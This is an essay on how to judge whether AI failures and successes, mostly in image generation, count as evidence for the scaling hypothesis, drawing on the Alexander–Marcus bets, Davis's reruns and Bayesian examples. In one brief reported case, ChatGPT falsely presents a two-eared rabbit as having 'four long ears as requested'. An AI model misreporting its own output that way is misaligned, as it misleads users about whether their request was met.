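People in 2020 should have interpreted GPT-2's mistakes roughly as the last row describes. Alexander pointed out that GPT-2 had about a billion parameters, while the brain's equivalent, by a guess he called "irresponsible", is 100 trillion. Even if that comparison is wrong, the scaling hypothesis did not imply that a model of GPT-2's size would reason reliably. GPT-2's failures were therefore only slight evidence against the hypothesis, although they were strong evidence against trusting the model.

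The row with two failures assumes they are independent. Two prompts about stirring drinks with unsuitable objects probably test much the same thing, so failing both should count for little more than failing one. Multiplying the probabilities of seventy failures on near-duplicate prompts would greatly overstate the evidence.

People need to write down the probabilities before the test. Otherwise, after a failure, a believer in scaling can too easily decide that success was never likely by that date, and lower their confidence in scaling only to 56% instead of 30%.

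### When "not enough scale yet" becomes untestable

A task forecast depends on many assumptions besides the scaling hypothesis: that the model was big enough, that its training data contained the right parts, that the prompt was clear, and that the judge was competent. The physicist Pierre Duhem argued in 1906 that an experiment tests a whole group of assumptions together, so a failed prediction shows that at least one of them is wrong but not which one. A defender of the scaling hypothesis can therefore always blame one of the other assumptions, and will sometimes be right.

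The philosopher Imre Lakatos proposed a way to tell good rescues of a theory from bad ones. As *The neuroconnectionist research programme* (2022) explains, he saw scientists as working in research programmes, each with a core that its supporters won't give up and a surrounding belt of assumptions that they can change. A programme is progressive if it keeps producing new predictions, some of which come true, and degenerating if its supporters mostly go on confirming very similar ideas.

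*Bell Meets General Philosophers of Science* (2025) gives the standard example of a good way to rescue a theory from a failed prediction. When Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, astronomers kept Newton's laws and proposed that an unknown planet was pulling on it. They could then look for that planet, and they found Neptune. Astronomers later tried to explain Mercury's orbit the same way, predicting a planet called Vulcan, but nobody found it.

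Replying "not enough scale yet" to a failure can either make a testable prediction or shield the scaling hypothesis from evidence. Suppose a defender predicts that a model of the same design, trained with 100 times more compute, will pass 80% of new prompts like the failed ones. That prediction is testable, as the prediction of Neptune was, and if training compute grows fivefold a year, anyone can check it in about three years. But if the larger model fails and the defender just asks for another factor of 100, the defender has started to protect the hypothesis from every possible result. A defender who never gives an amount of compute has made the hypothesis untestable from the start.

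*Stagnant Lakatosian Research Programmes* (2024) notes that Lakatos's approach can't specify a time scale for progress, and according to *String Theory and General Methodology; a Reciprocal Evaluation* (2009), both giving up a programme and sticking with it can be rational under his rules. Since Lakatos's rules don't settle when a bettor should concede, the terms of the bet have to set the date.

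Critics can also make their position untestable, by answering every fix with a new failure and saying the underlying problem remains. Marcus, however, promised to post a video admitting he was wrong if a GPT-10 that was "just bigger" than GPT-3 could read whole novels, watch whole films, answer subtle questions about the characters and say when to laugh. This is a bold test, but it may be impossible to run because it requires a model that is "just bigger". Developers now add reinforcement learning and tools to nearly every leading model, so a model could do everything on Marcus's list without meeting his condition. Defenders of scaling, meanwhile, are tempted to count every new training method as more scale.

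### Which failures weigh most

The most informative failures are those that persist or get worse as developers increase the size of models in one family. These models usually share most of their training data and methods, so comparing them isolates the effect of size much better than retesting GPT-2's prompts on InstructGPT. Marcus used such evidence when he cited the first BIG-Bench results, in which scores rose with size on many tasks but not on others. He quoted the conclusion that progress would need "new approaches, rather than scale alone".

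*Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) tested models on 13 tasks about simple 3D shapes. Scores on six tasks rose by 18 to 42 points from the Qwen3.5 model with 0.8 billion parameters to the one with 27 billion, while scores on the other seven changed by at most 6.4 points. One of those seven tasks was to count the cubes of each colour in an object made of 10 to 15 coloured cubes, given two views of it. People got every count right 93.3% of the time. The best of 16 models, including some from leading laboratories, did so 7.2% of the time.

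All-or-nothing marking can hide progress, but it explains only part of this failure. Even when each count was marked separately, the 12 open-weight models were right only about a third of the time for colours that were present. This looks like a real weakness that a 34-fold increase in size did not fix.

When the researchers trained the 27-billion-parameter model on 800 examples of the task, however, its score rose from 3.0% to 68.6%, so the limit was not fixed. They trained only the language part and left the image-processing part unchanged. A small separate program could also recover the exact counts for 65% of objects from the image data that reached the language part, so the information was already there but the model had not learned to use it. The failure therefore counts against the idea that size alone would produce this ability within that range, but not against the idea that a neural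 network can have it.

Failures can also persist across a model family because its models share a flaw. *CritICL* (2026) suggests, but did not test, that models of different sizes repeat each other's mistakes partly because they share tokenizers, training data and methods. A forecaster should therefore look for the same pattern in a second family. The cube-counting task partly passes this check, since scores also stayed close to zero in Google's Gemma4 models.

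A mistake that becomes rarer as models grow is poor evidence of a limit, so how often a failure happens at each size matters, as well as whether it happens at all. Some mistakes also do more harm than others. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ARBOR*, classified the mistakes that an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model made in long chains of reasoning. When the model drew a conclusion that its earlier results did not allow, the odds of a wrong final answer were nearly three times as high as in other attempts of the same length on the same task. The odds barely changed when the model repeated the work for a result it already had. A forecaster comparing model sizes should therefore track the mistakes that lead to wrong answers.

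Slow improvement is harder to interpret. *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) studied arithmetic and algorithmic problems of increasing length in one model family. The chance of a correct answer fell roughly exponentially with length. Larger models could handle longer problems, but the length they could handle grew less than proportionally with their size. Suppose the length a model can solve half the time doubles whenever its size quadruples. A model that manages 20 steps would then need to be 16 times as large to manage 80. Scaling could therefore overcome its failure at 80 steps, but a large enough model could easily arrive after a bet's deadline.

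Changing how a model is trained can improve a capability that increasing its size barely improves. *SLR* (2025) found that larger base models were only slightly better at logical reasoning, and that even the largest did worse than models trained to reason. Those results count against a version of the scaling hypothesis in which adding parameters is enough. They hardly affect a version that also includes reinforcement learning, so people need to say before the test which version they are defending.

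A score that falls steadily as models get larger is stronger evidence against that narrow version of the hypothesis than a score that stays flat, because the hypothesis predicts improvement. But a decline can still reverse, as it did on hindsight neglect when GPT-4 got almost everything right. The evidence is therefore strongest when the decline continues in the largest models available.

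## Deciding what a success says about scaling

Alexander won his bet with Vitor when GPT-4o drew all five scenes correctly in June 2025. It is less clear that scaling caused the success. The prompts had been public for three years, so OpenAI might have trained on them, and OpenAI had also changed much more about its models than their size.

### Marcus's reply to Alexander

Astral Codex Ten's announcement of the win described the bet as about whether AI would "master image compositionality". Marcus replied the next day, agreeing that Alexander had won and that GPT-4o was markedly better than DALL-E 2. But he thought Alexander had proved a small claim about five prompts and taken credit for a much larger one.

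His main objection was contamination. He had stayed out of the bet in 2022 because he thought it was "a stupid bet". He argued that generative models can memorise anything, and that developers can make extra training data to fix any known problem. He also argued that very different mechanisms can produce the same answer, so a few correct pictures are weak evidence of how a model made them.

Marcus then tried some new prompts. In one, he asked GPT-4o for five characters on a stage: a one-armed person, a five-legged dog, a three-headed bear, a child holding a donkey, and a doctor holding a bicycle with no wheels. GPT-4o failed four times in a row. In the first picture, the man had two arms, the bear had two heads and the bicycle had a wheel. Marcus found half a dozen clear failures in less than an hour, predicted that such failures would still be easy to find at the end of 2027, and offered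 Alexander a new bet.

The stage prompt is much harder than any in the original bet. If a model drew each character correctly 80% of the time, independently of the others, it would get the whole scene right 33% of the time and fail on four attempts in a row 20% of the time. Marcus said GPT-4o did well on prompts people had already discussed and worse on others. But his new prompts were also stranger, so we can't tell whether novelty or difficulty caused the failures. GPT-4o succeeded when he tried a prompt closer to those in the bet, a nightclub scene in which a scientist holds up a blue frisbee with a red basketball resting on it.

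### Alexander's harder prompt

Alexander had already reported a prompt that GPT-4o couldn't get quite right. He asked for a picture of a fox wearing lipstick, with a red basketball under its arm and a raven on its shoulder. The raven was to have a key in its mouth, and the fox was to be reading a newspaper with a headline about the bet.

He compared the model to a person who hears a long prompt once and has to hold it all in working memory. He admitted that he couldn't prove this, and that the comparison is odd because the model can see the prompt the whole time. He expected the problem to go away once models could plan a picture, draw part of it, check the prompt and then draw the rest. In his view, AI differs from people by degree, in the depth of the patterns it can match.

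Marcus and Alexander agreed that GPT-4o failed on hard prompts but explained the failures differently. Alexander's explanation predicts trouble with long prompts. Marcus thinks the models lack a proper grasp of parts and wholes, which should also cause trouble with short prompts.

### Davis's repeated tests

Ernest Davis has tested short prompts of this kind several times. *Rerunning experiments on text to image generation with unusual object/body part specifications* (Davis, 2025) reports reruns of 17 experiments that he and Marcus first tried on DALL-E 2 in 2022. ChatGPT had three chances at each prompt, and Davis described the mistake after each wrong picture. That feedback made the test more generous than taking the best of three.

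In November 2024 ChatGPT had failed on 11 of the 17. One was "a rabbit with four ears". According to Davis's 2024 report of the same title, ChatGPT drew two ears and then, after a correction, presented another two-eared rabbit as having "four long ears as requested". By July 2025 it could draw the rabbit at the first attempt, and only four of the 11 failures remained:

| Prompt | What was still wrong after three tries |
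|---|---|
| An airplane with eagle's wings | It had ordinary wings as well |
| A coffee cup with many holes | The coffee would have run out |
| A white bike with the parts you push with your feet in orange | Only one pedal was visible |
| A white bicycle with no wheels | The chain was wrong |

The number of successes therefore rose from 6 to 13. Davis also reran the prompts that ChatGPT had passed, and none of the answers got worse, so the result avoids the problem with Alexander's GPT-3 retests. If the two versions had been equally good, the chance that all seven changes would be improvements would have been less than 1%.

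GPT-4o clearly failed to combine parts as instructed only in the airplane picture. The other three pictures arguably matched the wording but showed objects that would not work, so they are better evidence that GPT-4o didn't understand how cups and bicycles function. The model also failed Davis's one new prompt, for a bicycle with both pedals visible and correctly aligned.

Working memory can't explain why ChatGPT failed to draw a four-eared rabbit, but the rapid improvement counts against the view that such failures marked a fixed limit.

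As of May 2026, Davis's *Reports on Informal Experiments* listed no later rerun of the image tests, so the evidence about newer models comes from other people's prompts.

### The horse and the astronaut

In 2022 Marcus popularised a simple test. Image models could draw an astronaut riding a horse, but when he asked for a horse riding an astronaut, they usually drew the astronaut on the horse again. In *Image generation*, he repeated the test in June 2025 on Google's newest image model.

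| Date | Model | A horse riding an astronaut |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Imagen | 0 of 4 |
| June 2025 | Imagen 4 | 0 of 4 |
| April 2026 | ChatGPT Images 2.0 | Right in the one picture posted |

The 2026 picture was more complicated than Marcus's test required. A Twitter user had asked for a horse riding an astronaut riding a pelican riding a bicycle, and Willison (2026) posted the result. All the roles are correct, but this is only one picture, and the person who shared it may have made others.

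Marcus has never claimed that models are unable to draw a horse riding an astronaut. In *It's like déjà vu all over again*, he describes an earlier test of Google's Gemini in which he got one correct picture out of three after rewording the request several times. He concluded that the model could draw the scene but didn't understand that the phrase described it. Success at the first attempt is therefore better evidence of understanding than success after rewording, which is evidence that the model can draw the scene.

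The horse prompt is now so well known that it's a poor test of either. *Spectral Evolution Search*, a 2026 paper on image generation, includes it among its sample pictures. A less familiar reversal is more informative. A commenter on Language Log's *More of GPT-5's absurd image labelling* reported asking three systems for a photograph of a cake eating a cat. ChatGPT and Gemini got it right, but Midjourney drew a cat eating a cake.

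Larger tests from 2026 show that models still do worse on unusual combinations. Lei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Text-to-Image Models Inductivist Turkeys?*, gave ten open models 113 pairs of concepts that rarely occur together and 113 common pairs. On a scale from 0 to 1, the models consistently scored somewhat lower on the rare pairs (0.80 to 0.90) than on the common ones (0.92 to 0.99). Li (2026), in *Easier Painting than Thinking*, likewise found that 38 image models were still limited when a prompt combined many elements.

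Some specific weaknesses are much worse. Watches in advertisements nearly always show 10:10, and Marcus had complained in 2025 that generated watches did too. In *It's Always 10:10*, Cazzaniga (2026) asked image models for three clocks showing 2:35, 6:50 and 11:20. The 20 current models got all three right in 34% of pictures, which would mean about 70% per clock if errors were independent. When the request included a drawing of the correct dial, they got all three right 75% of the time. So the models could usually draw the hands in positions other than 10:10, but often failed to turn a written time into the right picture.

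Individual reports are mixed:

- Keleher, in *ChatGPT Images 2.0 Still Can't Draw the Seven-legged Spider I Want*, asked for a spider without its left front leg. The model removed a leg, which earlier ones had failed to do, but it was the wrong leg.
- Language Log's *AI image (mis)labelling* (2026) complained in August that AI still couldn't label diagrams.
- Axios' *Hands on with ChatGPT's new image editor* (2026) described a joke diagram of a cat in which the labels for the eyes, brain and tail were all in the right places.

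These results may be a little out of date. Meow Apps' *ai image model comparison* (2026) lists newer models in December, including GPT Image 2.6 and Nano Banana 2.1.

### Did developers train on the prompts?

Outsiders can't inspect OpenAI's training data, so they can't rule out contamination in the 2022 bet. But contamination is a less convincing explanation than it first seems. Davis and Marcus's prompts had been public for two years when ChatGPT failed on 11 of 17, and the horse and astronaut example had been famous for three years when Imagen 4 failed on it every time. If developers routinely fixed published examples, they would probably have fixed these sooner.

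An image model would also need correct pictures to copy. Until 2025, most of the published pictures for Alexander's prompts were failures, and a model that memorised them would have put the lipstick on the astronaut. Developers could have paid people to make correct ones, as Marcus suggested, but a $100 bet probably gave them little reason to.

Castillo's *Are AI labs pelicanmaxxing?* (2026) shows how to check whether models have been specially trained on a famous prompt. For years Willison had asked each new language model to write code that draws a pelican riding a bicycle, and people suspected that developers had started to train for it. Castillo combined eight animals with six vehicles to make 48 prompts, had seven models draw each one three times, and used another AI model to score the drawings. A model trained on the famous prompt should draw it better than its drawings of pelicans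 on other vehicles and other animals on bicycles would suggest.

Castillo found no clear sign of this. The pelican on a bicycle ranked 42nd of the 48 combinations, and no model had a statistically significant advantage on it after adjusting for the difficulty of each combination. The largest apparent advantage was 0.35 points on a five-point scale (*p* = 0.12).

The test could miss a small advantage because it used only three drawings per prompt from each model. The adjusted comparison would also miss an advantage that all seven models shared, because it measured each model against the average. A tester could still use the same method on Alexander's prompts, comparing the fox in lipstick with dozens of other animals wearing other things to see whether models draw the fox unusually well.

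### What changed besides size

A genuine success may still have little to do with scale. Image models changed in at least three other ways between 2022 and 2026.

OpenAI trained DALL-E 3 mostly on detailed captions written by another AI model, because captions from the web are often short and leave out which object has which colour or where things are. A model can't easily learn attribute binding from captions that don't mention the attributes, so better captions could improve this ability without a larger model.

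With GPT-4o, OpenAI moved image generation into a model that also handles language. Li, Zhang and Cui (2025), in *Have we unified image generation and understanding yet?*, found that the model's images did not reflect all of its language ability. They told GPT-4o to add three to every number they mentioned. It confirmed in text that "2" would now mean five, but when they asked for two dolphins, it drew two instead of five.

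This change probably explains much of Davis's result. In November 2024 ChatGPT still sent image requests to DALL-E 3, and by July 2025 it used GPT-4o's own image generator. OpenAI has not published the size of either, so we can't tell how much scale contributed to the improvement from 6 successes to 13.

In 2026 OpenAI added reasoning to its image model, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's new image model reasons before it draws*. TechCrunch's *ChatGPT's new Images 2.0 model is surprisingly good at generating text* reports that the model can search the web and double-check its pictures. OpenAI declined to say what kind of model it was. Checking a picture against the prompt is close to what Alexander thought would solve his harder fox prompt. But he left open whether this skill would emerge from scaling or developers would add it by hand, so a success by Images 2.0 would not settle which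 happened.

Lei and colleagues provide a rare comparison in which reasoning is the main difference. They tested BAGEL, an open model that can draw with or without reasoning first. Reasoning raised its score from 0.83 to 0.90 on rare pairs of concepts, and from 0.29 to 0.44 on prompts that changed a law of nature and described the result. A forecaster could easily mistake these gains for the effect of a larger model.

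Language models can now also produce pictures by writing code. Willison (2026), in *Code-driven AI illustrations are more useful than images from dedicated image models*, notes that models released in the second half of 2026 are much better at this. A program can specify exactly which object goes where, which avoids some of the problems of generating a picture directly.

In *What scaling does and doesn't buy you*, Marcus attributed the excellent graphics of Google's first Nano Banana model to scaling "and some other tricks", but complained that it still got parts and wholes wrong. Alexander guessed in 2022 that "a slightly better language model" would solve most of DALL-E 2's problems. GPT-4o's success fits that guess quite well, but a language model can improve through better data or design as well as through more compute.

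### One design at four sizes

The best way to isolate the effect of scale is to compare models that differ only in size. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Autoregressive Models for Content-Rich Text-to-Image Generation*, came close to doing this with Parti, a Google image model that predicts a picture piece by piece, much as a language model predicts text. They trained four sizes of the model on the same mixture of data. For each prompt, every size generated 16 pictures, and the same separate program selected the best one.

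| Parameters | Distance from real photographs (FID, lower is better) |
|---|---|
| 350 million | 14.10 |
| 750 million | 10.71 |
| 3 billion | 8.10 |
| 20 billion | 7.23 |

FID compares the statistics of generated pictures with those of real ones, so it is a poor measure of composition. The training loss also improved with size. Human comparisons of the two largest models on about 1,600 prompts are more useful evidence about composition. In 62.7% of cases, a majority of the five raters thought the 20-billion-parameter model's picture matched the prompt better. That model did particularly well on prompts that involved writing, unusual viewpoints or imaginary scenes.

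This is good evidence that scale helps a model follow a prompt. Size wasn't the only difference between the models, though, because the 20-billion-parameter one started with a text encoder (the part that reads the prompt) that Yu and colleagues had already trained on language. They had found that this pretraining helped only slightly at 3 billion parameters, so it probably explains little of the difference in results. A preference also doesn't show how often either model's picture was fully correct.

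The failures of the 20-billion-parameter model are just as relevant. It usually placed objects at random when the prompt specified left or right, and it almost always failed when a prompt gave numbers for two kinds of object. Yu and colleagues could get it to put the horse on the astronaut only with prompts like "a horse sitting on an astronaut's shoulders", and most of the pictures were still wrong.

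They pointed out that WordsEye, a rule-based program from 2001, could handle numbers, negation and positions precisely, although it could draw far fewer things. So in 2022 a critic could fairly say that making Parti nearly 60 times larger had not produced abilities that WordsEye had two decades earlier. But the Parti results don't show what an even larger model of the same design would have done. Later models, including the larger version of Infinity, handled positions much better.

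### How far one success should move an opinion

The Bayesian example for a failure also works for a success. With the same starting figures (60% confidence in the scaling hypothesis *S*, and an 80% chance of success if *S* is true or 30% if the rival view is), a success gives:

$$P(S \mid \text{success}) = \frac{0.6 \times 0.8}{0.6 \times 0.8 + 0.4 \times 0.3} = \frac{0.48}{0.60} = 0.80$$

Now suppose the prompts are public and proponents of the rival view expect developers to fix published failures. If success has a 70% chance under that view, the same result raises confidence only from 60% to 63%. A failure would lower it only to 50%, so neither result would be strong evidence.

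| Result | Its chance if *S* is true | Its chance if the rival is true | Confidence in *S* afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on new prompts | 80% | 30% | 80% |
| Success on public prompts | 80% | 70% | 63% |
| The same, if developers often leave published failures alone | 80% | 50% | 71% |
| Success on public prompts, then on new ones | 64% | 21% | 82% |
| Success on public prompts, then failure on new ones | 16% | 49% | 33% |

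The last two rows assume that the two results are independent once we know which view is true. They show why it matters so much whether Marcus's new prompts were a fair test. If the prompts were fair, GPT-4o's record looks like the last row. If they were too hard, a failure was likely under both views and should barely change anyone's mind.

The rival view also has more than one version. Vitor thought that truly solving the problem might require human-level AI, and accepted an even-money bet against success by 2025. GPT-4o's pictures are strong evidence against that version. They are much weaker evidence against Marcus's version, because he says he always expected models to learn particular prompts.

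Someone who thinks current methods lack something essential can say that OpenAI added the missing part when it redesigned the model. That reply is reasonable only if they can name the part and show that models without it still fail.

### A design that would test scale itself

A cleaner test would train one family of image models at several sizes, for example 0.5, 2, 8 and 32 billion parameters. Every model would have the same design, captions and ratio of training data to parameters, and would generate images directly from the prompt, without reasoning, prompt rewriting or a program that picks the best image. Training a few copies of the smallest models with different random seeds would show how much results vary by chance.

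After training, a program would generate 400 prompts describing scenes with familiar roles, such as a sailor carrying a goat, and 400 with the roles reversed. The developer controls the training data, so it could search the captions and remove any reversed scene that already appears in them. Each model would get one attempt per prompt, and people who didn't know which model had drawn a picture would answer a separate question about each element. With 400 prompts, the standard error of a score near 50% is 2.5 points, so a 15-point difference between two model sizes would be hard to attribute to chance.

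These invented scores show two possible outcomes:

| Parameters | Familiar roles | Reversed roles, if scale helps | Reversed roles, if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 60% | 8% | 8% |
| 2 billion | 76% | 29% | 9% |
| 8 billion | 88% | 54% | 11% |
| 32 billion | 94% | 73% | 12% |

In both outcomes the pictures get better overall, and a demonstration with familiar scenes would look equally impressive. Only the reversed scenes distinguish them.

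The developer could also publish a forecast before training the largest model. In the third column, the negative logarithm of the score roughly halves at each step, from 2.5 to 1.2 to 0.6, so Krajewski and colleagues' direct formula predicts a score of about 73% for the 32-billion-parameter model. Repeating the test with reasoning turned on at every size would then show how much of the improvement a smaller model could get without scaling up.
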